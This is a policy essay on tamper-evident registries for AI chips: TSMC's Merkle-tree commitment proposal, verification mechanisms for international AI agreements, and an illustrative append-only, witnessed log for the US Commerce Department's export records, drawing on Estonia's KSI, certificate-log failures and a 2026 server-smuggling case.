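Cankaya describes a Merkle tree as "the same mechanism behind Certificate Transparency", the system of public logs for website certificates. The mathematics is the same, but Certificate Transparency also depends on other organisations and rules that the TSMC proposal doesn't have.

| | Certificate Transparency | Cankaya's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the logs | Several independent operators | TSMC |
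| Who can read the entries | Anyone | TSMC, and perhaps cleared inspectors later |
| Who looks for false entries | Monitors and website owners | Nobody named |
| What happens to an unlogged item | Browsers reject the certificate | The chip works normally |

In practice, TSMC's tree would be closer to a trusted timestamp, which proves that a document existed by a certain date. That is still valuable, and much easier to introduce because only one company has to agree. A buyer such as Nvidia could take Google's role by accepting only chips that came with a proof, but smugglers' customers would not ask for one.

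### What TSMC would gain or risk

The strongest reason for TSMC to agree is that it may need to defend its records. TSMC warns in its annual report that it has little view of who ends up using its chips, and that it could be found in breach of export law if a customer diverted them. Since October 2024, it has been answering requests for information and documents about the suspected diversion of one chip. If investigators suspected TSMC of editing its files, an old root would be better evidence that the files were unchanged than the company's word.

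The chip industry has its own interest in such records. SEMI, its trade association, reports that a speaker called for a "secure, immutable, and queryable record" of every major manufacturing step, checked with methods such as hashes, to expose substituted or altered chips. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), from a session published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, presents the concerns of cloud and computer companies, whose customers rely on their hardware to keep data confidential.

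However, TSMC would be creating evidence that could be used against it. A proof might confirm that it made a chip for a company it should have refused, and it could no longer quietly correct an embarrassing mistake. The archive would also attract more requests from governments. TSMC lets only authorised staff see customers' production data, and customers might object to an arrangement designed to let inspectors see it later.

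Cankaya's estimate that the commitment "costs practically nothing" is right about the cost of computing. A tree over a billion chips takes about two billion hashes, which an ordinary computer can calculate in less than an hour. Most of the expense would come from checking old data, storing the records and random numbers for decades, and paying staff and lawyers to answer requests.

TSMC doesn't appear to have responded to the proposal. Cankaya posted a link to it on the forum LessWrong, but the proposal seems to have attracted no detailed published criticism.

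## Chip registries for international agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need to know how many AI chips the other had, and neither would rely on a registry that the other could edit. Shared records are therefore most likely to appear in proposals for international agreements. Three papers explain in some detail how states could declare their chips and check each other's declarations. Their proposals would make tampering with chips, seals and cameras detectable, but none includes a way to detect tampering with the list of chips.

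### Declaring chips to a central regulator

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI development. They assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to cheat. They favour tracking chips over searching for data centres, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to house AI chips, and developers may soon be able to spread a large training run over many sites.

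Their simpler method needs no new technology:

1. Each country reports which data centres house AI chips, and identifies and counts the chips.
2. Data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with "a central regulator", and the registry gets an update when a chip changes owner.
3. Inspectors visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips.
4. If a country could move chips between visits, the inspectors add cameras and monitor everything that enters or leaves.
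5. To reduce the number of sites to watch, countries could move their chips into a few large data centres. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely.
6. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites.

Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in under a year, while chips that can securely prove their own location are at least two years away. They don't specify who the central regulator would be or whether anyone else would have a copy of the registry. If the registry listed 60,000 chips at a Chinese site in March and 40,000 in June, and the United States saw only the June version, it would have no reason to ask where the other 20,000 went.

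### Declaring chips to a rival or a third party

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would require only organisations that own or use thousands of high-end chips to declare their computing clusters and what they used them for. A registry of individual chips is optional in this design, though Baker and colleagues think it would make checking easier.

Declarations of use would include model weights, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The Verifier would therefore run agreed tests on secure hardware, or on a computing cluster that both sides guard, instead of reading them directly. It might learn only whether the company had passed. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive but could have the same protection.

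The Verifier could be the rival government or a third party. Baker and colleagues say states may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

The choice of Verifier also affects who holds copies of the chip list. If each government gave the other a signed list of its chips, neither could alter a list unnoticed, because the state that wrote it could not change its rival's copy and the rival could not forge the signature on a different version. With a third-party Verifier, the rival might receive only a verdict and would have to trust the Verifier's account of what the list contained. Confidential testing can have the same effect even between two governments, if the list never leaves the secure hardware.

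### Chips that log their own work

Baker and colleagues give more attention to deleted records of what chips do than to deleted records of who owns them. In one of their designs, chips log traces of their activities for confidential analysis:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training a model or running one, and where in memory the model and data will be.
2. Approved low-level software on the chips checks these claims against the code and data, or records evidence for a later check.
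3. The chips sign a certificate of how they produced the result.
4. The Verifier tests the certificates on secure hardware.

A state might withhold an incriminating certificate, so each chip could also keep a count of the certificates it has produced, which can only increase. Suppose chip 6203 has produced 40 certificates and its owner hands over 39. The Verifier sends the chip a random number, as a landmark server does, and the chip signs that number together with its count. The signed count of 40 shows that a certificate is missing.

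A second check compares the certificates with the chip-hours available. A cluster of 5,000 chips provides 3.6 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the certificates account for only 2.9 million, the missing 700,000 equal about 970 chips running for the whole period. The state could reply that those chips were idle, so the Verifier would need other evidence, such as power meter readings.

The count makes the chip's log effectively append-only, even though the state being checked possesses the chip. However, this works only if the hardware is secure, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The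 log also cannot reveal a chip that the state never declared.

### What "tamper-evident" describes

Scher and Thiergart use "tamper-evident chips" as a heading for video surveillance, seals or packaging on chips, and possibly remote checks. They add that these measures can reveal a violation but not prevent it, so they need enforcement. Baker and colleagues apply "tamper-evident" to cameras, enclosures, devices that monitor network traffic, and secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved low-level software. Secure boot is tamper-evident if an owner could not easily disable it without leaving signs. Unless it is also tamper-proof, inspectors would have to examine random chips for those signs.

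In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) proposes tamper evidence as the general standard for hardware in AI treaties. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies avoiding the rules would mostly exploit software weaknesses. Well-funded groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use to extract secret data. A government could rebuild circuits in a laboratory, but only one chip at a time, so a more serious danger is that it would insert a back door at the factory.

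Ansari concludes that security can be imperfect as long as companies and private groups find cheating more expensive than obeying, and a government that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that others can find later. Ansari compares this standard to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. It is sensible given how often hardware security has failed, but the evidence has to appear before the forbidden training causes harm.

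One of Ansari's sources of evidence is "registry inconsistencies", which gives a cheating state a reason to alter the registry. Suppose a state takes 500 chips to a laboratory to extract their device keys and replaces them with chips from another site. An inspector who read a replacement chip's serial number would find it registered at the other site. If the state could persuade the registry's custodian to change the 500 entries, the inconsistency would disappear. The registry would have to be tamper-evident too, but Ansari applies that standard only to hardware.

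Ansari rates a chip registry as a strong fit for a treaty and likens it to the accounts kept of nuclear material, but does not name a custodian. Ansari also credits *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* with proposing "blockchain-based chip serialisation", but that paper suggests only that its registry "could incorporate" such a tool to track chips across borders. If rival states ran the blockchain together, it would be an append-only record with several custodians, and none of the other proposals comes as close to that. The paper does not specify who would run the blockchain or what each entry would contain.

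The table applies the five questions to the three main papers.

| Question | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries? | Data-centre operators and governments | Large owners and users, and chips for their own activity | Not stated |
| Who holds copies? | A central regulator | Depends on the Verifier and the secrecy rules | Not stated |
| Would anyone notice a change or deletion? | An inspector, if the chips no longer matched the registry | Yes for chips' activity, but not necessarily for ownership | Not addressed |
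| Who may check? | Inspectors | The Verifier, and employees for some declarations | Probably a treaty body |
| How does the custodian correct errors? | Updates for new owners, but no rule for errors | The Verifier can ask for clarification, but there is no rule for the record | Not addressed |

Without a rule for corrections, a state that honestly corrects a miscount may appear to its rivals to be hiding chips. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful in resolving such ambiguities. A commission could do this more easily if the original entry were still available to compare with the correction.

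### Committing to a list without revealing it

A state may not want to give a rival a list of its data centres. It could instead give the rival a root hash of the list and reveal an entry only when inspectors ask for it.

Suppose a state has four sites. Each site's entry is a four-digit number. The first two digits give the site's map square, and the last two give its number of chips in thousands. The state adds a secret random number to each entry, as TSMC would need to do for its manufacturing records, and uses the same toy hash as before.

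| Site | Entry | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 12, 40,000 chips | 1240 | 37 | 981 |
| Square 58, 25,000 chips | 5825 | 65 | 620 |
| Square 31, 60,000 chips | 3160 | 46 | 638 |
| Square 77, 15,000 chips | 7715 | 52 | 101 |

The first two hashes combine to give 951, the last two give 495, and the root is 896. The state gives its rival the number of entries and the root.

Inspectors then draw the third entry by lot. The state reveals 3160, the random number 46 and the hashes 101 and 951. The inspectors recalculate the root, get 896, and travel to square 31 to check that it holds 60,000 chips. If the state has secretly moved 20,000 of them, it cannot claim that the entry was 3140, because that entry would give a root of 556. The inspectors have learned nothing about the other three locations.

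The root would also help when a rival found a site by other means. If a satellite photographed a data centre in square 45, the rival could ask to see the site's entry. If the state had not declared the site, it could not add an entry to a list whose root the rival already held, so it would have to admit the omission or refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate.

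As with TSMC's records, the rival could guess the entries if they didn't include random numbers. Trying every combination of 50,000 possible data centres and up to a million chips in each would take a high-end graphics card about five seconds.

None of the three papers proposes this for a list of chips. Baker and colleagues describe something similar for checking what people have asked an AI model without storing everyone's data. A company would give the Verifier hashes of the data, the Verifier would choose some at random, and the company would keep the matching data for later analysis. The same procedure would work for data centres.

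### Military sites, old chips and secret factories

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that states could shield their data centres or deter attacks. Committing to the list by hash would reduce the danger at first, but inspections would gradually reveal the sites. If inspectors drew 5 of 100 sites at random each year, they would have seen about 40 different sites after ten years.

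Chips already sold are harder to register. Scher and Thiergart write that there are millions of them and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They hope that new laws, strong political support and the small number of manufacturers would make it possible to find a significant fraction of them. Baker and colleagues also think inspectors could trace the locations and owners of many older chips. Until that happened, a state's first declaration would be hard to check. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is so uncertain that if China left 200,000 chips off its first list, the United States would probably be unable to prove it, and an append-only log would preserve the list without revealing the omission.

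New chips are easier to count because few plants make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the plants and the machines they depend on could probably prevent secret production for years, although highly capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips. Ansari warns that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. Metering devices and other controls inside chips could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. A registry could be ready sooner, so Ansari wants states to start agreeing on standards for one now.

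A state could also declare a site but lie about it. Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check to detect false declarations: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The checks are largely independent, so an interview might still reveal a lie that the power sensors did not detect.

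For the whistleblower programme, companies would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier had secured. Visits would all last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had made a report. An engineer could read the employer's declaration on a supervised computer and report, for example, that a project had used far more chips than the declaration stated. The state might try to show its engineers an accurate declaration and the Verifier a false one. To prevent this split view, the Verifier would hash the version on the computer and compare the result with the hash of the declaration it had received.

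This check depends on many people knowing about any violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But Baker and colleagues concede that a government could confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and that fewer people will know enough to report one as AI takes over more of the engineering.

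## Adding an append-only log to the Commerce Department's record

The hashes that would let a state commit to a secret list of data centres could also protect the US Commerce Department's record of exported chips. Commerce would keep the record private, but outsiders would hold enough evidence to expose a change. The following design is an illustration and is not part of the Chip Security Act or any published proposal.

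### An illustrative design

Commerce would still be the only party with all the readable data. It would keep its database and also run a log containing one hash for each export, transfer, location check or correction. Valsorda, who runs logs for website certificates, describes such logs as a way to make a centralised system accountable without making it harder to use.

1. An exporter, auditor or landmark operator reports an event to Commerce.
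2. Commerce writes a readable entry with the date, the name of whoever reported the event and the number of the chip's previous entry. It adds a secret random value, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and puts the hash at the end of the log.
3. Every hour, Commerce sends the new root hash to the witnesses, with a proof that the log has only grown.
4. Each witness checks the proof and signs the root.
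5. Commerce sends a receipt to whoever reported the event. It contains the entry, its random value, an inclusion proof and the signed root.

The witnesses could be Commerce's inspector general; the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress; and the export-control agencies of three allies, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If every root needed signatures from four of the five, a split view would take at least three corrupt witnesses, so the two American ones could not sustain it alone. This safeguard matters because the president can dismiss the inspector general, who works inside the department. The log could continue with one witness offline, but any two could stop it by refusing to sign.

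### One chip's history

Suppose the log contains only the history of chip 5307. Each event has a three-digit code. The first digit is 1 for an export, 2 for a transfer, 3 for a location check and 4 for a correction. The other two digits identify the site, or are 00 if a check could not rule out that the chip was in China. The toy hash is the same as before, and its inputs are the code and the random number.

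| Month | Event | Code | Random number | Hash | New root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Export to company A in Johor, site 27 | 127 | 48 | 581 | 581 |
| March | Resale to company B in Jakarta, with the site mistyped as 46 | 246 | 22 | 312 | 315 |
| April | Failed location check | 300 | 73 | 589 | 778 |
| May | Correction of company B's site to 64 | 464 | 36 | 492 | 356 |

The March entry stays in the log after the correction, so anyone who reads the history can see the typing mistake, when Commerce corrected it and what the record contained in between.

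In June a smuggler bribes a BIS official to erase the record of the failed check. The official could delete the readable entry, but the log would still have the hash 589 in third position, and Commerce could not show an auditor what it stood for. The landmark operator could, using its April receipt. The receipt contains the code 300, the random number 73 and the hash 315, which together give 778, the root that the witnesses signed that month.

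If the official also removed the hash from the log, the three remaining entries would have the root 129. The witnesses have already signed 778 for a log of three entries and 356 for a log of four, so they would refuse to sign 129. Replacing the failure with a successful check at site 64 would not work either. With the same random number, the root would be 444, and with a real hash function no proof could show that this log extends the one with root 778.

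That leaves the official two better options. One is to add a false correction in June, stating that the landmark had malfunctioned. The log would accept the correction, but the failure would remain visible above it. An auditor could list every correction that turned a failure into a pass, and Commerce could require a second official to approve each one.

The other option is to intercept the result in April, before it reaches the log. The landmark operator would not get a receipt, but would not complain if they had also taken a bribe. Commerce could guard against this by logging each order for a check before the check takes place, so that an order with no result would stand out.

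The real log would be much larger but still easy to handle. If two million chips abroad each had one export entry and four check entries in a year, the log would contain 10 million entries. An inclusion proof would need 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, because 10 million is between 2²³ and 2²⁴. A consistency proof would need at most 25 hashes. The entry hashes would take up 320 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Yeti2024, a single certificate log, has about 1.5 billion entries, according to the internet traffic monitor Cloudflare Radar.

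### Estonia's registries

Estonia has protected state registries with hashes for years. After the country stopped keeping its land register on paper, two of its officials, Saartee and Vali (2011), explained why the registry needed protection in *How to Ensure the Integrity of the Electronic Land Register*. They ask readers to imagine that one day a John Smith owned every property in the country. Digital signatures protected the documents people submitted to the register, but Saartee and Vali did not yet know how to make sure that someone would immediately discover an unauthorised change to a database entry.

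The land register, the business and succession registries, court files and several other state databases now use KSI, a timestamping system built by the company Guardtime. *Blockchains for Governmental Services* (Martinovic, Kello and Sluganovic, 2017) explains how it works. An agency sends KSI the hash of a record and keeps the record itself. KSI combines all the hashes that arrive in a short period into a Merkle tree and returns a receipt to each sender. A group of servers votes on the root of each tree, and KSI adds the agreed roots to a larger tree called the hash calendar. From time to time, it publishes the calendar's top hash in a newspaper. Even someone who took over the whole system couldn't rewrite its history undetected, because the printed hashes would contradict the new version.

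A timestamp alone does not expose a deletion, because people may not think to ask for a missing record. Each new record in the succession registry therefore includes the hash of the previous one, according to Osula (2019), in *Blockchain in Estonia & Project PRIVILEDGE H2020*, a presentation for Guardtime. If someone removes a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches the record before it. In 2016 the health service began a project to protect its activity logs with KSI, as an "additional layer of security" for patients' records, according to e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital services. Commerce could likewise log the name of every employee who opened or edited an entry.

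Martinovic and colleagues identify two limits of KSI that would also apply to Commerce. First, KSI detects a change only when somebody compares the records with their hashes, so the chance of detection depends on how often agencies do this. With 10 million entries, Commerce could run the comparison automatically every night. Second, KSI cannot restore lost data, so Estonia has begun to keep copies of important registries abroad, in "data embassies" under its own legal jurisdiction. Commerce would need backups too, because a hash can prove that a failed check existed but cannot recover its contents.

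The most serious criticism of the Estonian system is that it depends on one supplier. *Failures of public key infrastructure* (2024), a survey of 53 years of such systems, criticises Estonia for putting a company in control of critical infrastructure, with few opportunities to change the arrangement. Osula, who worked for Guardtime, said in 2019 that the government could connect its services to KSI autonomously, but that would not make KSI easier to replace. The study by Martinovic and colleagues, which the Estonian government helped to fund, is favourable overall but calls for more research on how such systems would withstand insiders and hostile states. Commerce could reduce its dependence on a supplier by adopting the open formats that certificate logs use.

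### Other governments' experiments

Britain tried a design closer to the one sketched above. The UK Government Digital Service's *Guaranteeing the integrity of a register* (2015) takes Certificate Transparency as its model and uses restaurant inspections as an example. A restaurant could display its hygiene rating with a proof that the rating was in the official register, and another proof could show that the register still contained all the old ratings.

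Readers commenting on the post pointed out that a restaurant whose rating had fallen from four stars to one could still display a valid proof of the four-star rating. In the same way, company A could use its January receipt to show that chip 5307 was in Johor, even after selling the chip. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one for that chip. An auditor would have to ask Commerce for the chip's whole history. The links between entries would reveal whether one was missing from the middle, but to be sure that Commerce was not withholding the latest entry, the auditor would have to match every hash in the log to a readable entry.

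The British government later built append-only registers of subjects such as countries, local authorities and allergens (Government Digital Service, *Technical features of a register*, 2016). By 2021 there were 51, and the government closed the service that March. *Final performance* (Trendall, 2021) quotes Gavin Freeguard, a data consultant, as saying that the service had "not had the buy-in it needed". Few people have a motive to falsify a list of countries, so the registers' users had little need for protection against tampering. Smugglers have a clear motive to alter a record of AI chips, but Commerce's log would also fail if auditors never used it.

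In 2025 Commerce calculated the SHA-256 hash of a report on US economic growth and posted it on nine public blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Posts 2nd Quarter Gross Domestic Product to the Blockchain* (2025) calls this a "proof of concept for all of government". Since the report was public, anyone could check it against the hash. Commerce could post the root of a secret record just as easily, but witnesses would need to check that each root extended the last.

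The precedent closest in subject is SLAFKA, a prototype shared ledger for nuclear material built by Finland's nuclear regulator, the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They based it on the regulator's accounting database. A nuclear plant can see only the material it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator can see and verify every transaction, according to the Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* describes a demonstration with three fictional operators and three fictional regulators (national, regional and global). The demonstration suggests that companies and several layers of government could share a ledger without seeing each other's secrets, but it did not include participants with anything to hide.

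### Existing witnesses

Commerce could use existing witness software. The transparency.dev post *Can I get a witness network* describes the ArmoredWitness network, which can serve many kinds of logs because a witness compares roots and proofs, and these have the same form for certificates and chips. Google's TrustFabric team operates all the witnesses in that network, and the post calls for more independent operators. The team also runs witnesses that follow a common specification, but Google warns against relying on the development versions.

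Small organisations can run witnesses too. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists several run by the company, including a test witness it promises to support until December 2029. An allied export agency could probably run one with a few staff. But Commerce could not simply use today's volunteers, because a witness to a government record should have a legal duty to report a bad root and a named official to report it to.

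### How one flipped bit ended a log

An append-only log can expose even the smallest change, so a single small error can ruin it. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring service called Cert Spotter raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and calculated their root, which did not match the root Yeti had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the error to entry 65,562,066.

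Andrew Ayer took the correct hash of that entry and flipped its bits one at a time until the result matched a hash in Yeti's tree. The two hashes, which he posted to a mailing list, differ only in the last bit of the first byte, which should have been 10110111 but was 10110110 in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It could have kept the signed root only by finding a certificate with the faulty hash, which is infeasible for the same reason that forgery is. Correcting the hash would have meant signing a second root for a log of the same length, which is what a dishonest operator would do. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers stopped relying on it for new certificates.

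Websites were unaffected, because browsers already required receipts from more than one log. Seven earlier logs had failed with equally little effect on the public. More have failed since. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, reports unrecoverable database failures in other Yeti logs, and Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, reports that Google retired Yeti 2025 after unrecoverable errors.

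If Commerce had only one log, a similar fault would be more serious. The simplest protection would be to run two logs on separate computers, perhaps one at Commerce and one at the GAO, and give exporters receipts from both. Commerce could also recalculate the root from the readable entries before asking the witnesses to sign it, which would have caught Yeti's error in time. If a log failed anyway, Commerce could start a new one and make the last good root its first entry.

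A dishonest official might blame a deleted entry on a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. An auditor with the original entry could use Ayer's method to test that excuse by trying all 256 possible single-bit errors in the entry's SHA-256 hash, which would take a fraction of a second. If none matched, a single-bit error would not explain the deletion.

### Secrecy and sales figures

Export data are confidential by law, which appears to rule out a log that outsiders can check. Subsection (h) of the US Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to withhold licence applications, companies' reports and the results of investigations from the public, unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Even the names of licence holders can be sensitive. In *Lessner v. Commerce*, a case published by Justia and brought under an earlier export law, the department argued that identifying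 licence holders could help their competitors.

The log would avoid most of this problem because the witnesses would see only hashes, roots and proofs. A cautious lawyer might still object that a hash is derived from confidential information. The Secretary could remove the doubt by finding that publishing the roots is in the national interest.

The same subsection gives some of the witnesses more access than they would need. Congress's right to see the data extends to the GAO, so the GAO could read any entry as well as sign the roots. It could share confidential data only with Congress. Commerce must also share information with other agencies that enforce export controls. The subsection's access rules don't cover allied governments, which is a good reason to limit an allied witness to the hashes.

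Hashes would not hide the number of entries. If the log grew by 300,000 entries in the month after Nvidia released a new chip, an investor could make a good guess about foreign sales. As with TSMC's records, confidential witnesses or dummy entries would solve this. If dummy entries brought each week's total to 250,000, the log would grow by 13 million entries a year and have room for 10 million real ones.

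Dummy entries could, however, help the official hide the failed check. After deleting its readable version, the official could claim that the hash 589 had been a dummy. To prevent this, each dummy would need its own readable entry, marked as a dummy, and its own random value. Commerce would have to produce both on request. With a real hash function, nobody could find a random value that made a dummy match the hash of a genuine entry.

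### Are audits and criminal penalties enough?

A sceptic could fairly argue that Commerce doesn't need an append-only log. Most government databases operate without witnesses, federal law already forbids officials to destroy or falsify records, and the inspector general audits BIS. Nobody has produced evidence that BIS staff have altered chip data.

These safeguards work well once somebody suspects a change. But the inspector general's recent audit took its list of inspections from BIS's own database, so it would probably have missed a deleted case. Penalties may also deter less when the profits are large. Conspiring to break the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the dummy-server case still had about $510 million worth of servers diverted to China in a few weeks of 2025, and a fraction of a per cent of that sum would be a substantial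 bribe.

A better argument against the log is that a plain copy would give much of the same protection. Commerce could send its whole database to the GAO every night, and the GAO could check for entries that had changed or disappeared. The law already allows this, the copy would also serve as a backup, and neither agency would need to understand Merkle trees. If Congress is the only body that will ever rely on the record, the copy may well be enough.

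The log becomes more useful as other people come to depend on the record. An exporter accused of failing to report a sale could produce a receipt from the log, which it could not get from a copy of the record at the GAO. An allied government could confirm that the record had not changed since March without receiving American companies' customer lists. Commerce could also keep the log and send the GAO the nightly copy, which would let the GAO match the entries to the hashes.

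### Could BIS run it?

BIS has outdated computers and too few inspectors, and the official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act includes no money for a database. It is reasonable to ask whether such an agency should take on a new technical system.

Setting up the log would take little work. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes how two people set up production certificate logs named Gouda and Halloumi, each on one person's machine, using published software and another operator's notes. Such logs can be dependable. Tuscolo2025h2 ended its run with 100 per cent uptime by Google's measurements (Valsorda, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). But software bugs are a risk for small operators, and one forced IPng Networks to retire a log.

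Most of the work for BIS would be connecting the log to its old systems, protecting the signing key, issuing receipts to hundreds of companies and investigating every mismatch. Its managers left some overseas inspections open for years and might do the same with alerts from the log. The objection is therefore fairly strong as an argument about management, though weak as one about technology, and it is a reason to let another office run the log.

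BIS could also begin with its existing inspection database, which contained only 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years. An inclusion proof for a log of that size would need 10 hashes. A trial on that scale would cost little and would show whether anyone followed up the alerts.

### False entries and dummy servers

A log would also keep false entries. The dummy-server case, which prosecutors announced in March 2026, shows how many one scheme could produce. The defendants are a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department does not name the company, but Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro.

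Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers and helped prepare false documents naming it as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Some of the dummy servers from the manufacturer's August 2025 audit allegedly reappeared at the Commerce Department's inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer for the relabelling. The defendants are presumed innocent.

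Commerce's log could have recorded the sale and a successful audit, with every root properly signed, while the servers were in China.

The log could still have helped investigators afterwards. Suppose the August entry had included hashes of the auditors' photographs and list of serial numbers. If one of those serial numbers turned up on a working server in China, nobody could replace the list or the photographs without being detected. Investigators would know what the auditors had reported and could compare the photographs with those from the later inspection, which showed some of the same replicas. The log would work better if each entry recorded a claim and its source, such as "the auditor reported 400 servers", instead of stating that the servers were there.

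Officials might also trust a false entry more because it came with a valid proof. The transparency.dev article *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that a log is behaving correctly but forget to check whether its entries are safe to rely on. For a warehouse of servers, that second check would involve switching some of them on.
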